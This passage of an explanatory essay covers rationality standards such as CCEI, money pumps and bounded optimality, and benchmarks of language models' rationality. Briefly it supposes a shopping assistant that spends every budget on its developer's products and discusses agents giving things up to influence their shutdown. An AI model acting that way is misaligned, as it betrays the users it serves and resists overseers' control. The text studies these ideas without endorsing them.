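To calculate the index, one shrinks the agent's budgets when comparing bundles until the contradictions disappear. In each choice, the agent had a budget of 10 and rejected a bundle that cost 8. With a budget below 8, it could not have afforded that bundle, and the choices would not contradict each other. The budgets have to shrink to 80% of their original size, so the CCEI is 0.8. A fully consistent agent scores 1.

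In this example, a CCEI of 0.8 seems to mean that the agent wasted 20% of its money, since it could have had exactly the same drinks for 16 instead of 20 by buying each bundle at the other set of prices. But *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives another example with a CCEI of 0.8 in which the same rearrangement would save 35%. Calling this waste also assumes that the agent could have reached the same level of satisfaction for less, but when GARP fails, no utility function exists that could measure that satisfaction.

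The index can also miss large differences in behaviour. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each make ten purchases. Alice follows one set of preferences nine times and another once, while Bob alternates between the same two sets. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on how severe the worst contradictions are, not how often they occur. Alice's greater consistency would matter to someone deciding which of them to trust with a budget.

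An alternative is to ask how much money an opponent could extract. The earlier shopper prefers each phone to the one that costs $50 less, but prefers the cheapest to the most expensive. If he has the $400 phone and $100 in cash, he will pay a dollar to exchange them for the $450 phone and $50, another dollar to exchange those for the $500 phone and no cash, and a third dollar to return to the $400 phone and $100. He then has what he started with, minus $3, and the cycle, called a money pump, can begin again.

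The same can happen to the buyer of coffee and tea. A trader buys four coffees and two teas for 8 at the first prices, and two coffees and four teas for 8 at the second prices. The agent pays 10 for each of these bundles at the other set of prices. By selling it both, the trader gains 4, or 20% of what the agent spends. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this idea into an index and applied it to records of food spending. They found many violations of the axioms, but a trader could have made little money from most of them.

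As with Dutch books, the loss is possible but not certain, and a shopper who notices his trades are going in circles can stop. The danger is greater when an AI system spends someone else's money. Buchanan and Foster point out that a trader who exploited such a system would take wealth from the person who delegated the decisions to it.

### Joining beliefs and preferences

An agent could state coherent probabilities, satisfy GARP, and still fail to act on its beliefs. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) provide a test of belief and choice together. They prove that an agent's purchases of assets with uncertain payoffs satisfy a single axiom if and only if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function explain all of them. Concave means that each extra dollar matters no more than the one before, so the agent never seeks out risk for its own sake.

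Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents. An agent with $10 buys 12 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. Since it chose more of the expensive tickets, it must think that rain is at least 60% likely. Otherwise, moving some money to the dry tickets would have given it both a higher expected payoff and less risk. Later the prices are reversed, and the agent, now with $100, buys 70 rain tickets and 120 dry ones. By the same reasoning, it must now think that rain is at most 40% likely.

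GARP doesn't detect this because the agent couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets the first time, so its purchases don't form a cycle of revealed preferences. But no single belief about the weather is consistent with both purchases, and they fail Echenique and Saito's test.

People's choices often violate expected utility theory too. In the experiments Echenique, Imai and Saito report in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, most participants' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, but they didn't respond to price changes strongly enough to fit expected utility with a single set of beliefs.

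### Evaluation without labelled answers

Most AI benchmarks need an answer key, which people have to write and may get wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the theorems of de Finetti, Afriat, and Echenique and Saito to evaluate language models without an answer key. The tester generates artificial problems, such as lists of related events or budgets to divide between goods, collects the model's answers, and calculates how inconsistent they are.

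For probabilities, the penalty is the most an opponent could win for certain per unit staked, which is 0.10 for the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5. For purchases, it is 1 minus the CCEI, or 0.2 for the coffee and tea. Andrews constructs a similar index for Echenique and Saito's test by ignoring small enough differences between payoffs. Developers could also use any of these penalties in training to push a model towards consistent answers.

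All three theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions, which distinguishes the proposal from a collection of separate consistency checks. A tester who checked only that "rain and wind" was no more likely than "rain" would have missed the contradiction among 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, whereas de Finetti's theorem covers every contradiction that the probability axioms rule out. If a model passes, no further analysis of the same answers could show that it violated the standard, though additional answers could still reveal a violation.

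Passing also doesn't show that the model's objective is good. The theorems guarantee that some beliefs and some utility function fit the answers, but these can be anything. A shopping assistant that spent every budget entirely on its developer's own products would satisfy GARP, because it would be maximising the quantity of those products. Andrews says that a model's beliefs and utility function could both be terrible, and he presents the penalties as a supplement to other evaluations.

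The result also depends on which axioms the tester chooses. The standard behind Echenique and Saito's main test rules out caring more about money in some circumstances than in others. But someone who needs a taxi only when it rains has a good reason to buy extra tickets that pay out if it rains, however unlikely rain is. The standard also rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would want a cautious system to have. Economists have tests for weaker standards that allow each of these preferences. The main test covers only payoffs in money.

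With language models, it is also unclear who is choosing. A developer can tell a model to act as a weather forecaster in one conversation and a retired investor in the next, and it isn't clear that the two should agree. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, so that the model isn't penalised for following its instructions. But a good result then applies only to that role, and users who write their own instructions may get less consistent behaviour.

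Within a role, Andrews wants testers to present the same problem in different words and count the contradictions. The tester excuses an inconsistency only if the role has changed, so they have to decide whether each prompt changes the role or just the wording. "You are advising a cautious client" could do either. This is the same difficulty as deciding whether two trips count as the same outcome.

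Finally, a test with few budgets is easy to pass. Suppose an agent faces the two sets of coffee and tea prices and divides its 10 at random each time. It violates GARP only if both of its bundles would have cost less than 10 at the other prices. Each bundle has a one in three chance of this, so the agent fails one time in nine. Otherwise it gets a perfect CCEI of 1 without having any preferences. With 20 separate pairs of budgets like these, its chance of passing falls below 10%. Andrews notes that an earlier GARP test of GPT-3.5 used only two goods and a relatively small number of budgets. He suggests using richer problems, since a model can answer far more questions than a person would.

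To interpret a CCEI, a tester needs to know how the test works but doesn't need data from other people or models. A score of 0.95 is unimpressive if random choices on the test usually score 0.97, but it is much better evidence of consistency if they usually score 0.6.

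## Disputes over which standards of rationality apply

Inconsistent choices count against a system only if it ought to satisfy the axiom they violate. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about which standards reasoners ought to meet, and the same answers can score well under one standard and badly under another.

### Cohen's argument

Psychologists found systematic errors in judgement, which led some people to conclude that ordinary reasoners lack the competence to handle many problems and rely on simple shortcuts instead. *Reason and Rationality* calls this the view that the experiments have "bleak implications". The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could establish this view.

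Cohen argues that philosophers justify a rule of reasoning by comparing it with people's considered judgements about particular cases and adjusting the rule until the two agree. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason have to start from the same judgements, so the standard and the ability have to match. Cohen concludes that wrong answers must come from something else, such as lapses of attention, just as fluent speakers make grammatical slips in a language they know.

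Cohen also thought that some of the experiments really tested intelligence or education. In his view, someone who has never learned Bayes' rule and gets the medical test question wrong is ignorant of some mathematics, not irrational. Stanovich counts the same gap in knowledge as a source of irrationality.

The philosopher Edward Stein replied in 1996 that the standard for reasoning and people's actual reasoning ability can differ even if both start from ordinary judgements. Philosophers working out how people should reason may revise those judgements in light of mathematics and arguments that most people have never encountered. A psychologist describing how people do reason is not justified in making the same revisions.

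In research they summarised in 2000, Stanovich and West tested whether reasoning errors are random slips. If errors came only from lapses of attention, a person who made one on a logic problem would be no more likely to make one on a statistics problem. But scores on several such tasks correlated at 0.25 to 0.40, so the errors are at least partly systematic. This doesn't prove that the psychologists had the right standard, since people who share an unusual reading of the questions would also make systematic errors by that standard.

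### Linda

The best-known dispute about how people interpret a question concerns the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination. Of the 142 students asked which statement was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller".

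That choice breaks the conjunction rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that 5 out of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and that 4 of those 5 are active feminists. The probability of "bank teller" is then 5%, and the probability of "bank teller and active feminist" is 4%. The second probability can't exceed the first, whatever the numbers, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

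In ordinary conversation, though, people assume that a speaker chooses words for a reason. A reader who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. In the example, only one woman in 100 fits that description, so the longer phrase would be the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by changing the shorter option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. When people rated the probability of each option, the share who broke the rule fell from 82% to 57%. The conversational reading may explain some of the errors, but many people still made the error with the clearer wording.

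Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, disputed the standard itself. Under one respected view, probability theory applies only to repeated events, so it does not apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. He also pointed out that "probable" can mean plausible in everyday speech. He favoured questions about frequencies, such as how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. In experiments by Klaus Fiedler that Gigerenzer often cited, 91% of participants broke the rule when they ranked the statements by probability, but only 22% did when they estimated numbers out of 100.

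Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar effect. In a question about men who had had heart attacks, switching from percentages to numbers out of 100 reduced violations from 65% to 25%. They considered the error real but avoidable when the question makes the groups easy to picture. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, published a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Frequency questions eliminated the error only when the experimenters also removed the unrelated options from the list and used Hertwig's less ambiguous wording. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently.

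Stanovich and West proposed settling such disputes by testing which answer able people prefer. If the conversational reading is the more sensible one, they argued, able people should favor it. In their sample of 150 students, the 29 who followed the conjunction rule had SAT scores 82 points higher on average than those who broke it. Stanovich and West took this as support for the rule. They saw reason to doubt the standard Bayes' rule answer to some base-rate problems, however, because students with higher scores were no more likely to give it.

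Students with high SAT scores have usually studied more mathematics and are practised at guessing what a test-maker wants, so their agreement with the test-maker isn't independent evidence. The method also uses intelligence to decide which answers are rational. A tester who kept only the problems on which intelligent people do well would produce a rationality test that correlates with intelligence, even if the two were unrelated.

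### Limited time and computation

The conjunction rule is quick to apply, but many rational standards require far more calculation than anyone can do. Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, raised this problem in 1955. He described the task as replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that is possible for creatures with limited information and computing capacity, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

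Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A person selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above $300,000 instead of trying to work out when the best offer will arrive. The seller still has to choose the threshold. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), say that Simon's approach describes real behaviour well but never became a general account of how limited agents ought to decide.

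Gigerenzer went further with ecological rationality, the idea that a simple rule is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. For example, a person judging which of two cities is larger could use the single most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as having a top football team, and ignore everything else. A 1999 comparison of methods on 20 sets of real data found that this rule, called take-the-best, was right on 71% of new cases, using 2.4 clues on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, used 7.7 and was right on 68%. Regression had fitted the original data slightly better, but partly by fitting chance patterns that didn't recur. A tester who deducted marks for ignoring relevant information would therefore have penalised the more accurate method. The rule does worse in environments where the ignored clues matter more.

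Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask a more general question: given an environment and fixed limits on time and computation, which way of thinking gives the best results? The answer may be to stop early. Imagine a machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, which could happen at any moment in the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely. The figures come from Russell and Subramanian:

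| Method | Time needed | Reward if it finishes | Chance of finishing in time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Thorough | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

Suppose a machine must process each letter before the next one arrives. Its thorough method gives better answers than its quick one but may not finish in time, so the machine should use the quick one. If the next letter always arrived after exactly eight seconds, both methods would finish and the thorough one would be the better choice. Judging which method is rational therefore requires knowing the deadline.

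The same reasoning can make some classic biases look sensible. Suppose someone estimates an unknown quantity by starting from a number they have just seen and adjusting it step by step. Each step takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before. At some point the next step isn't worth taking, so the person stops with an estimate that is still too close to the starting number. The CART counts this bias, called anchoring, as an error, but on a resource-rational account it can be a reasonable way to save time by giving up some accuracy.

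This kind of explanation is easy to abuse, because a researcher who can choose the assumed limits after seeing the error can excuse almost any error. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, finds the work otherwise promising, but says in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that with enough assumptions one can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a program well designed for the limits of human hardware. Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists have used "bounded rationality" without specifying the limits. They propose committing to definite assumptions about a person's limits and environment, then deriving the best strategy and comparing it with behaviour. The explanation is convincing to the extent that independent evidence supports those assumptions.

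### Russell's four kinds of rationality

Russell's "Rationality and Intelligence" (1997) distinguishes four things AI researchers might mean when they say they want a rational machine. He and Subramanian had already defined them in 1995.

A machine with **perfect rationality** always acts to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has received. It must compute instantly, because it might have used any time spent thinking to do something better. In chess, it would have to find the best move without using any time on its clock. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists for any non-trivial environment.

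Calculative rationality requires only that the machine eventually produce the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every possible continuation meets this standard, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

Metalevel rationality means choosing the best combination of thinking and acting. A game-playing program that did this would examine only the continuations worth examining and would move as soon as further thought was no longer worth the time. But working out which calculations are worthwhile also takes calculation, and is often harder than choosing the move.

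Bounded optimality applies to the program rather than to its individual moves or calculations. A program has it if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments for which its designer intends it:

best program = the l, among all programs that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the set of environments E. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. Most can't play chess at all. But the number is finite, so some program must do at least as well as all the others, even though nobody knows which.

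This guarantee is Russell's main reason for defining machine intelligence as bounded optimality. He takes intelligence to be the ability to act successfully. Perfect rationality would be the obvious ideal, but it gives designers little guidance because they can't build a machine that achieves it. He also thinks the usual question of which action is rational has no answer for a limited machine, because it amounts to asking what the machine should do when it can't calculate what it should do. In his view, one can only ask which program would do best across all the situations the machine will meet.

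If Russell is right, intelligence and rationality are the same evaluation target. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is also based on success in achieving goals, but it doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Russell's does, and it applies to a particular machine in a particular set of environments rather than to all computable environments.

Under his definition, the best program for a limited machine may wrongly say that the ball costs 10 cents if answering quickly saves enough time for other questions. A tester who accepts bounded optimality therefore can't infer irrationality from one such mistake and has to examine performance across the intended range of tasks.

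Comparing systems by bounded optimality, however, can favor the one that performs worse. Suppose a small machine scores 39 on some set of tasks, and no program could raise its score above 40. A large machine scores 70 but could reach 95 with a better program. The small machine is much closer to bounded optimality, but almost any user would rather have the large one. Even a thermostat might be bounded-optimal. Users need to know how well a system performs, while the gap between its actual and possible performance matters mainly to its designers.

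The designers usually can't measure that gap either. Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, like the letter sorter. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. They were cautious about making bounded optimality the subject of AI as a whole, writing that the idea "may, or may not, stand the test of time". A tester can still apply part of the idea by comparing systems on the same tasks with the same amount of computation.

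All four notions assume that someone has specified the utility. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue that language models look irrational because researchers evaluate them against goals other than the ones they were trained for. A model trained to predict human writing might repeat the common wrong answer to the Linda problem because people often write it. This may explain the mistake, but a user who wants to know the odds still gets a wrong answer.

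*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) rejects the idea that rationality is the same as maximising utility. It proposes calling agents that merely maximise utility "ethical" and reserving "rational" for a broader concept connected with having reasons. "Ethical" is a poor label, since an agent can maximise a wicked utility function. But the objection matters to testers, who can't tell from a list of correct choices whether a system worked them out or recalled them.

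### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Even with unlimited time, people disagree about some of the axioms of choice. The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
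| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and also prefer D to C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same and D pays five times as much. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Calculating expected utilities gives the same result. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring D to C means that it is less.

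When Allais gave Leonard Savage a problem of this kind, Savage chose A and D, a pattern his own axioms rule out. After laying out the tickets as above, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. When Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people the arguments on both sides in 1974, most of those who had violated the axiom kept to their choices, so reflection doesn't always lead people to Savage's view. Someone might also defend the choices in the same way as the choice of Iceland, by saying that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail.

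The American economist and defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg published another counterexample in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When a prize depends on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first suggests that red is more likely than black and the second suggests the opposite.

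The choices make sense for someone cautious who judges each bet by its worst case. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so they choose red. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, but the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3, so they choose "black or yellow". In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule of this kind. A medical system that made Ellsberg's choices would be inconsistent under Savage's axioms but not under theirs.

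### Does coherence require a utility function?

Some writers on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it will sometimes give up things it could have kept without sacrificing anything else. They expect highly capable AI systems to stop making such mistakes and so to behave like utility maximisers. They call the mathematical results behind this argument coherence theorems.

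In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that an agent who violates their axioms must lose anything. That conclusion needs a separate argument, usually a money pump, and Thornley thinks the money-pump argument for completeness fails.

Consider again the student who can't choose between medicine and music. Suppose she has a place to study medicine with a $1,000 scholarship. She swaps it for a place to study music, since she doesn't prefer either. Later she swaps the music place for a place in medicine without the scholarship, again because she has no preference. She is now $1,000 worse off. But she can avoid this loss if she also refuses any option that is worse than something she has already given up. She would then refuse the second swap, and her preferences would still be incomplete.

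The AI safety writers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued later in 2023 that such an agent could often do better by committing in advance to certain trades, and that it would then behave as though its preferences were complete. The strength of this argument depends on whether the agent can make such commitments and on which trades it expects. Thornley is still right about the theorem, because showing that some agents have a reason to complete their preferences does not prove that every coherent agent must have done so.

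Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had raised a different problem in 2018, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can assign values to entire histories of the world. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises the function that gives the highest value to its exact sequence of twitches. We can predict something about an agent from its having a utility function only if there are limits on what the function can depend on, much as Afriat's theorem needs the assumption that more is better.

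The student's rule also creates a practical problem for testers. She would refuse a place in medicine without a scholarship if she had previously held a place with one, but might accept it if she had started with music. A tester who recorded only the two options in front of her would count these answers as inconsistent. Incomplete preferences may also be useful. Thornley has proposed training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they would not give anything up to influence when it happens. An evaluation that penalised incomplete preferences would give such agents a lower score for having the feature he intended.

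### What to decide before the test

No standard of rationality suits every purpose, so a tester has to choose one and explain the choice. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) describes the ideal theory as requiring a complete and consistent order of preferences, which is more than Thornley would demand. For a system that will advise cautious investors, a tester might keep the conjunction rule but allow Ellsberg's choices. The tester also has to specify which outcomes to treat as the same, or the Allais choices may not count as a violation.

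Results also depend on how much computation a system is allowed. A language model may get the Linda problem wrong when it has to answer at once and right when it can write out its reasoning first. Each result applies only to the conditions that produced it. Testers should therefore match the permitted time, length of reasoning and tools to the intended use, and give competing systems the same allowance.

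Finally, the tester has to decide how respondents should read each question and check that they do read it that way. In the Linda problem, the tester must decide whether "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers and whether "probable" refers to mathematical probability. But a question that explains how the groups overlap nearly gives away the answer. To find out whether a system would notice the overlap unprompted, the tester may have to use the ambiguous wording and ask afterwards how the system interpreted it.

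All of this has to happen before anyone sees the answers. Kahneman joked in 1981 that his critics recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". A company testing its own model would be similarly tempted to excuse the model's errors, while a competitor would be tempted to condemn them.

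## What rationality tests of language models have found

Researchers have tested language models against standards of rationality by asking them what a rational agent should do and by giving them choices to see what they do. They have also checked whether models' forecasts are consistent with one another and whether models can predict their own success. Models change so quickly that results from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, though they show which problems later models have overcome.

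### Knowledge of rational choice

*Rationality Report Cards* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for language models, now called STEER, that resembles an economics exam. It divides rational decision making into 64 "elements", which are abilities that can be tested by questions with right answers. Some are basic skills, such as arithmetic and Bayes' rule. Others concern one person's choices, such as keeping preferences transitive or ignoring money already spent. The rest involve games against other people or decisions on behalf of a group.

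In a talk also titled *Rationality Report Cards*, Leyton-Brown explains how the questions are made. The researchers write a template by hand. One template describes two card games and asks which to play to maximise expected utility, with blanks for the entrance fees, the chances of winning and the prizes. A language model rewrites the story, for example with slot machines instead of cards, and each new set of numbers gives a new question. The team produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 of the elements this way and checked a tenth of them by hand. The questions vary in difficulty, with levels called grades as in school, and in setting, such as gambling, medicine and jobs. The team scores both accuracy and robustness, for example by comparing a model's average across settings with its result in the worst one.

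The team also had to decide which answers to count as right where the theory allows more than one. The answer key assumes risk neutrality, so a model that prefers a certain $45 to an even chance of $100 loses marks, even though its choices may satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Users choose which elements go into a model's "rationality report card" and can reverse the scoring so that risk aversion earns marks. The "independence" element tests whether a preference between two options stays the same when a third is added, which is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name.

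Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best throughout. It was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7, which includes the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to sell something than one would pay to buy it. It did no better than chance from grade 9 on, where the task is to find the best response to an opponent's move. Asking models to explain their answers helped, mostly on the easier questions.

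Some of the errors had little to do with rationality. In one of Leyton-Brown's examples, GPT-4 Turbo was off by $2,000 when it added three gambling losses. A model that can't add will also fail questions about expected utility, just as people with weak arithmetic do badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. STEER-ME, a 2025 successor, applies the same approach to supply and demand.

### Problems that mislead people

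Other researchers give models the problems that psychologists use to reveal errors in people. According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that early language models departed from rational choice more than later ones did.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, combined questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields: psychology, cognitive science, decision making, economics, game theory and the study of groups. They sorted the measures into theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, and practical rationality, which concerns decisions. This is close to the distinction between epistemic and instrumental rationality. They tested 20 models from 2022 to 2024 and compared them with published results for people. They also gave the cognitive science measures to a few reasoning models,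 which work through a problem at length before they answer. Here are some of those results, on a scale where 1 is the most rational:

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing cards to test an abstract rule | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning about causes | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
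| Judging logic despite one's beliefs | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 17 measures | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Problems like the bat and the ball no longer distinguish between these models. Every model scored 0, 0.50 or 1 on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events. This suggests that the measure has only two questions, so the zeros may be less alarming than they look. This measure counts as much towards the average as the whole Cognitive Reflection Test.

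Several of the 17 measures are questionnaires on which people describe themselves, for example by rating how much they rely on reason or intuition. These have some validity for people because researchers have compared the answers with behaviour. Nobody has made that comparison for language models, and a model's report that it prefers careful thought may only repeat the admirable answer that people usually give.

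Zhou and colleagues score a model as more rational if it is less willing to take risks, and also if it is less loss averse. They measure loss aversion by offering an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50. A model that accepts this bet gains marks for avoiding loss aversion, but the same willingness to take risks would lower its score elsewhere in the benchmark.

The games raise a similar problem. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 40 points if both cooperate and 25 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 12 and the other earns 50. Refusing to cooperate earns more points whatever the other player does, so refusal counts as rational when the game has a single round or a known last round. In the tests of group rationality, the game has no fixed end and models are scored on cooperation. A model that always cooperates therefore does well on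 these tests but scores zero on the games with a known end.

This may partly explain why most models, including GPT-4, did worse than people on the game theory tests, but nearly all did better on cooperation and coordination. The prompts also told models to act as a human player while maximising their own earnings. People often cooperate in such games, so a model that cooperated may have been following the instruction to act as a human player.

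### Familiar questions

A model can also score well on these problems by recalling published answers. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by changing the names and numbers in the Cognitive Reflection Test and in problems about base rates and the conjunction rule. In one problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the task is to find when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47. In the new version, the patch takes 24 days, so the answer is day 23.

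Eight models scored about the same before and after the changes. GPT-4o got 88% both times. All the scores are multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had 17 questions. If so, the eight models together answered 55 out of 136 correctly before and 53 after.

This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating stored answers, because 47 would now be wrong. But it doesn't show that they would solve an unfamiliar problem, because the new questions have the same structure as the old ones. A model that has learned to subtract 1 from the number in any lily-pad problem will pass both versions.

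A stricter check changes the question so that the familiar answer is wrong. Leyton-Brown asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about a company that has spent $700 million on a project and would need another $500 million to finish it, while the expected return has fallen to $473 million. The model mentioned the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of money already spent, and correctly recommended abandoning the project, since finishing would cost more than it would return. With the remaining cost lowered to $400 million, finishing would return $73 million more than the remaining cost, but the model again mentioned sunk costs and recommended abandoning the project.

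GPT-3.5 Turbo had apparently learned that the answer to a question about sunk costs is usually to give up. An evaluator who asked only the first version of this question would have scored the model's answer as fully correct. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that evaluators generally judge the results of reasoning and not the reasoning itself.

### Choices tested against the axioms

Tests of consistency are less prone to this problem because there is no stock answer to recall. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in problems about risk, time, other people's welfare and food. Andrews reports that the average CCEI, which is 1 for perfectly consistent purchases, was above 0.997 in all four areas. That is higher than people score in comparable experiments. Shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% would typically have removed every contradiction. But each problem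 had only two goods, which made consistency fairly easy.

Later studies applied other standards and found more violations. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found incoherent probabilities and circular preferences that an opponent could exploit with Dutch books and money pumps. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Chen's, because the models were different and an agent can be perfectly consistent in dividing budgets while violating the independence axiom, which GARP doesn't test.

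Buchanan and Foster published a more detailed study in July 2026. They had 12 models choose between two investment portfolios at a time, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first. Buchanan and Foster wanted to find what a model prefers when its instructions leave the choice open.

The models did well on the economic content of the choices. All 12 scored perfectly on preferring a portfolio that was better in both respects. Transitivity scores were between 0.957 and 1, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857.

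The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. A model offered two identical portfolios should be equally likely to choose A or B. Nine of the 12 models strongly favoured one letter, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means equal treatment. In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one already on offer. The addition should not change the ratio of A choices to B choices. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The models usually ranked the original two portfolios in the same order as before, but the strength of their preference changed.

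Buchanan and Foster argue, correctly, that favouring a letter has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, but the bias also affects how to interpret the other scores. For transitivity and most of the other tests, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel the bias. The near-perfect scores therefore describe the averaged preferences. When a user asks a model only once about two portfolios it values almost equally, the answer may depend on which came first.

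Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences with the formula

value = expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. For Qwen 3 (14B), a model from Alibaba with a β of about 0.003, the values are 4.6 and 8.9, so it should choose the riskier portfolio. For Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, β is about 0.011 and the values are 3.6 and 0.5, so it should choose the safer one. Both models are consistent, and a client could be unhappy with either.

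Training can change such preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on portfolio pairs held out of training. When they aimed for 0.0001, they measured 0.000087. Both results are close to their targets but miss by more than the stated margins of error, contrary to what Buchanan and Foster say. Retraining also nearly removed the model's bias towards one letter. All the pairs came from one narrow kind of problem, so the experiment doesn't show that the new preference would carry over to, say, choosing insurance.

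Developers more often change a model's behaviour by giving it a role. Andrews reports that when Wen (2025) told models to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts, the models' choices satisfied GARP much less often. A company that wants a financial assistant would therefore have to repeat the test with its own instructions.

### Forecasts and evidence

A tester can check forecasts for consistency in much the same way. If a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and then cuts taxes should be 20%. A forecast of 30% would contradict the other two. Andrews describes checks of this kind by Paleka and colleagues (2025), who measured each contradiction by how much correcting the forecasts was guaranteed to improve them.

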